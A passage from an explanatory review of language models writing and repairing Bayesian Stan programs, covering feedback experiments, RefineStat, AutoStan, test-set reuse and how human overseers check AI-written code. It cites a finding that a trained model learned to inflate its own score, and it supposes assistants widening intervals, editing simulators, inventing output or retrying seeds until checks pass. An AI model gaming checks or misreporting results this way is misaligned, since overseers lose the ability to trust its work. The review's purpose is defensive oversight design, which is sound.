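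Diagnostics didn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini, which the pooled figures exclude, repaired 41% of its programs without feedback and 18% with diagnostics. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired all of its programs without feedback and 71% with diagnostics, although its percentages suggest it had only about seven to repair.

Both experiments started with faulty programs, so they don't show how often a false alarm would lead a language model to break a correct program.

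### Why a passed test suppresses repair

Passing an execution test is no evidence that a program is free of these faults, but Xu and colleagues conclude that telling the model all checks had passed gives it false confidence that nothing needs fixing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 75% of the planted faults with no feedback, 25% after a message that all checks had passed, and 100% with diagnostics.

The wording of the messages may explain part of the difference. The "no feedback" message suggested that the program might be wrong, and a plain request to review the program might have produced a repair rate between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite effect, repairing 75% of the planted faults after a passed test and 58% without feedback. An overseer can avoid the problem by reporting execution tests only when they fail, or by adding that these tests don't check the statistics.

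The benefit of diagnostics also varied with the model's ability. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B repaired none of the planted faults that required data to recognize, whatever the feedback. A weak model may receive a correct diagnosis, such as that its predictions are too narrow, and still fail to switch to a negative binomial likelihood, which would fix the problem. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, repairing 83% both with diagnostics and without feedback. GPT-5.1, whose ability was in between, improved from 33% to 92% with diagnostics.

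Most of these percentages come from only 12 attempts per model, so the pattern is uncertain. Diagnostics did not help GPT-4.1 repair the planted faults, but they raised its repair rate on its own programs from 36% to 93%. The wording of the diagnostics can matter as well as the model's ability. When Xu and colleagues replaced raw diagnostic numbers with a plain-language explanation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's repair rate on the planted faults rose from 33% to 50%.

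### RefineStat: redrawing the part that fails

Some systems check a program while it is being written. RefineStat, by Kanda and colleagues, uses small language models. It discards the faulty part of a program and has the model generate that part again, without explaining what went wrong.

RefineStat checks each statement as the model writes it. It confirms that the distribution exists, that its arguments have valid names, types and values, and that the program defines every variable before using it. If a statement fails, RefineStat regenerates it. These rules would catch an invalid argument name, but probably not a variance passed as a standard deviation, since both are positive numbers.

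RefineStat then fits the finished program and computes seven diagnostics, including $\hat R$, effective sample size and the number of divergences. A program that passes at least five becomes a candidate. If a program passes fewer, RefineStat first redraws the likelihood, and after a set number of failures it redraws the prior. It selects the candidate with the best estimated predictive density for left-out observations.

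With this system, the share of programs that ran rose from about 10% to between 45% and 50%. The diagnostics also prevented some misleading comparisons. On one task, an unconstrained program by Llama 3 8B had a much better predictive score than RefineStat's program, but the score was unreliable because the unconstrained program's $\hat R$ was 4.13.

However, none of the seven diagnostics tests whether the statistical model suits the data. On a dataset of the ages and lengths of 27 dugongs, a 7-billion-parameter language model using RefineStat wrote programs that passed all seven, but their predictive score was 14 nats below an expert's program, or about 0.5 nats per animal. This gap is more than three times what Xu and colleagues allow.

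### AutoStan: improving a predictive score

*AutoStan* gives a coding agent much more freedom. The agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, receives 56 lines of general instructions and a short description of the dataset. After each change, it reads the held-out score and sampler diagnostics from a scoring script. It stops after three changes in a row without improvement, or after 20 iterations in total.

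The agent made sensible choices in most of the six experiments. On 500 observations with outliers, its first revision added a curved trend and a heavier-tailed likelihood, which improved the score by 0.84 nats. On a small dataset with 20 groups, it wrote a suitable hierarchical model immediately and rejected three later changes that lowered the score. On German football results, it tried a negative binomial likelihood and went back to the Poisson when the score got worse.

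The agent can't open the test data or read the scoring script. But the script passes the test outcomes to the agent's Stan program, which could use them in the fit or inflate the log densities it reports. *AutoStan* reports no case of this, but *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* found that a language model trained to maximize a score computed by its own programs soon learned to inflate that score. Models without such training rarely wrote programs that did this.

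In a forum discussion of *AutoStan*, a Stan user named Aki warned about overfitting and wrote that agents "do make silly things, too". Aki also wanted to see the scores of the intermediate models. AutoStan logs these, so an overseer can count the attempts before the best result.

### Tuning to the check

The number of attempts matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose ten revisions are as good as the original, and chance shifts each one's score on 75 held-out observations by about 0.012 nats. On average, the best of the ten will look about 0.018 nats better than the original. AutoStan's agent added a spurious bend to a linear relationship, and this improved the score, also on 75 observations, by less than 0.018 nats.

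In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) measured how much of this effect depends on the author seeing the test. A small language model repeatedly revised the instructions for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task, and the system kept any revision that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 60 questions, the measured gain was 6.8 percentage points too high when the model saw questions from the set and 4.6 points too high when it didn't. With 240 questions, it was about one point too high either way. Most of the overstatement thus came from reusing a small set. The tasks weren't statistical, so the sizes may differ for Bayesian programs.

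*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested several stricter rules for accepting program revisions with a reused test set and found that none reliably improved final results on held-out data. Such rules can still make the reported score more trustworthy. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) recommends telling the author only whether a revision was accepted. It also notes that repeated use of real benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

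Limiting feedback to "accepted" or "rejected" helps because it leaves few ways for the test data to influence later revisions. With 20 revisions and at most three acceptances, there are at most $21^3 = 9{,}261$ possible feedback histories. Hamm and Zhang use this count to bound the error of a reused test set when scores lie between 0 and 1. By their formula, one reused set in this example must be about 2.2 times as large as a set used for a single decision, whereas testing each revision on fresh data would require 20 sets.

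A language model could also widen its predictions until they pass. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the language model is told that too few observations fall inside its 95% intervals. If it sets the standard deviation to 1.5, the intervals will contain about 99.7% of observations. The held-out score falls by 0.13 nats per observation, within the 0.15 that Xu and colleagues allow. A check that also flags intervals for containing too many observations would catch this.

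Xu and colleagues observed that overly wide predictions hid faults. They don't report that a language model widened its predictions in response to feedback, so this step is an inference.

An assistant might edit the simulator to match a faulty model, but this is also an inference, because none of the experiments described here tested for it. For example, if SBC with a negative binomial simulator flags a Poisson model, an assistant with access to both programs could easily make the failure disappear by changing the simulator to a Poisson.

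### An overseer's procedure

No published experiment has tested a complete procedure for avoiding these problems, but the evidence supports five steps.

1. **Fix the model in writing.** Before any code exists, the overseer writes down the likelihood, the priors, the units and how the data were collected. The description should state whether each scale is a variance or a standard deviation. It should also list the checks, their thresholds and the number of simulations, so that nobody can adjust them after a failure.

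2. **Get an independent simulator.** A person or a language model in a separate conversation writes the simulator from that description, without seeing the analysis program. The overseer tests the simulator first. If the description specifies counts with mean 4 and variance 12, the average of 10,000 simulated counts should be within about 0.1 of 4. Using a second language model reduces the risk of shared misunderstandings but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies can make the same mistake.

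3. **Run the checks personally, with fresh random seeds.** This guards against invented simulation output and against reporting only the successful runs. If a faulty program fails a check 60% of the time, an assistant that tries five seeds has a 92% chance of at least one pass.

4. **Keep some checks unseen.** Detailed diagnostics help with repair, so the overseer can return full results from some checks and only a pass or fail from the others. For example, an assistant might learn that its Poisson program underestimates the variance and switch to a negative binomial. If the real problem is extra zeros, a hidden check on the number of zeros can still catch it. Once the assistant knows why a hidden check failed, the overseer needs a new one. A final set of held-out data should be used only once.

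5. **Start with the cheapest checks.** The overseer stops at the first failure, and repeats the sequence after each repair because a correction can introduce another fault.

The table gives approximate costs on one processor if each fit takes a minute:

| Check | Fits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate the coded densities, or compare log densities with a second program | 0 | Usually seconds |
| Remove the data and compare the result with the prior | 1 | 1 minute |
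| Fit the real data, then use sampler diagnostics and posterior predictive checks | 1 | 1 minute |
| Reorder the data or change the units | 1 per change | 1 minute each |
| Run SBC with 20 simulated datasets | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Run SBC with 1,000 simulated datasets | 1,000 | 17 hours |

Other orders are reasonable. A reply to Bob Carpenter's post about Alchemize describes first recovering parameters from simulated data, then running SBC, then checking the fit to real data. This order can expose coding mistakes before the analyst sees any real results, but it delays the quick checks on real data that catch misspecification.

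### Bob Carpenter's checks

Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's developers, has published several accounts of working with AI-written code. His methods for checking the code varied from case to case, as did how independent the checks were.

Carpenter, in *Show, don’t tell* (2025), describes a regression whose predictor is measured with error. The original program estimated the true predictor value for every observation and sampled poorly, with $\hat R$ above 1.2. Carpenter asked GPT-5 to integrate those values out of the model. If the true values have standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma_*$, the remaining variance of a true value after its measurement is

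$$\tilde v = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_x^2 + 1/\sigma_*^2}.$$

For a slope $b$ and noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the outcome's variance given the measured predictor is $\sigma^2 + b^2\tilde v$. If $\sigma_x$, $\sigma_*$ and $\sigma$ are all 1 and $b = 2$, that variance is 3, so a program that omitted the second term would make the outcome's standard deviation 1 instead of 1.73.

GPT-5's program gave the same results as a much longer run of the original, and Carpenter also planned to check the mathematics by hand. The comparison was a strong check because the original program existed before GPT-5 wrote anything. But it could have missed small errors, because every 100 draws from the original carried only about as much information as one independent draw. A run of 40,000 draws would therefore estimate each posterior mean with a standard error of about 0.05 posterior standard deviations.

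In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a function that calculates effective sample size for chains of different lengths. Carpenter reviewed it against Stan's existing version and made only a few style changes. A simple test for such a function is to check that it agrees with Stan's version whenever the chains have equal lengths.

The check was less independent in Carpenter (2026), *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo's inclined plane experiment*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the mathematical description, the Stan program and the simulator together in under five minutes. Carpenter read the result and judged that it would have earned a student an A. An expert's reading can catch many mistakes, but recovering gravity from the simulated data couldn't reveal a misunderstanding shared by the Stan program and the simulator. Carpenter reports no such mistake, but suppose both had treated a rolling ball as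 sliding without friction. A solid ball rolling down a plane accelerates at 5/7 of that rate, so the Stan program would recover 9.8 m/s² from the simulated data but return about 7.0 from real measurements.

According to *7 1/2 Schools* (2026), Carpenter and Brian Ward wrote the code for a new sampler called Walnutpie themselves and used Claude to review and test it. One contributor to drezap's 2026 Stan forum thread, *Using AI Generated Code*, advises checking AI-written code until one understands all of it.

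Human-written analyses need independent checks too. *7 1/2 Schools* also reports an error in a baseball dataset that Carpenter had used in a case study ten years earlier. Mitzi Morris, another Stan developer, found the error by comparing the data with the original paper, and Claude traced its source. One row combined two players named Williams and listed 205 hits in 636 at-bats with a batting average of 0.251. Batting average is hits divided by at-bats, which is 0.322 for this row, so a one-line invariant check would have flagged it.
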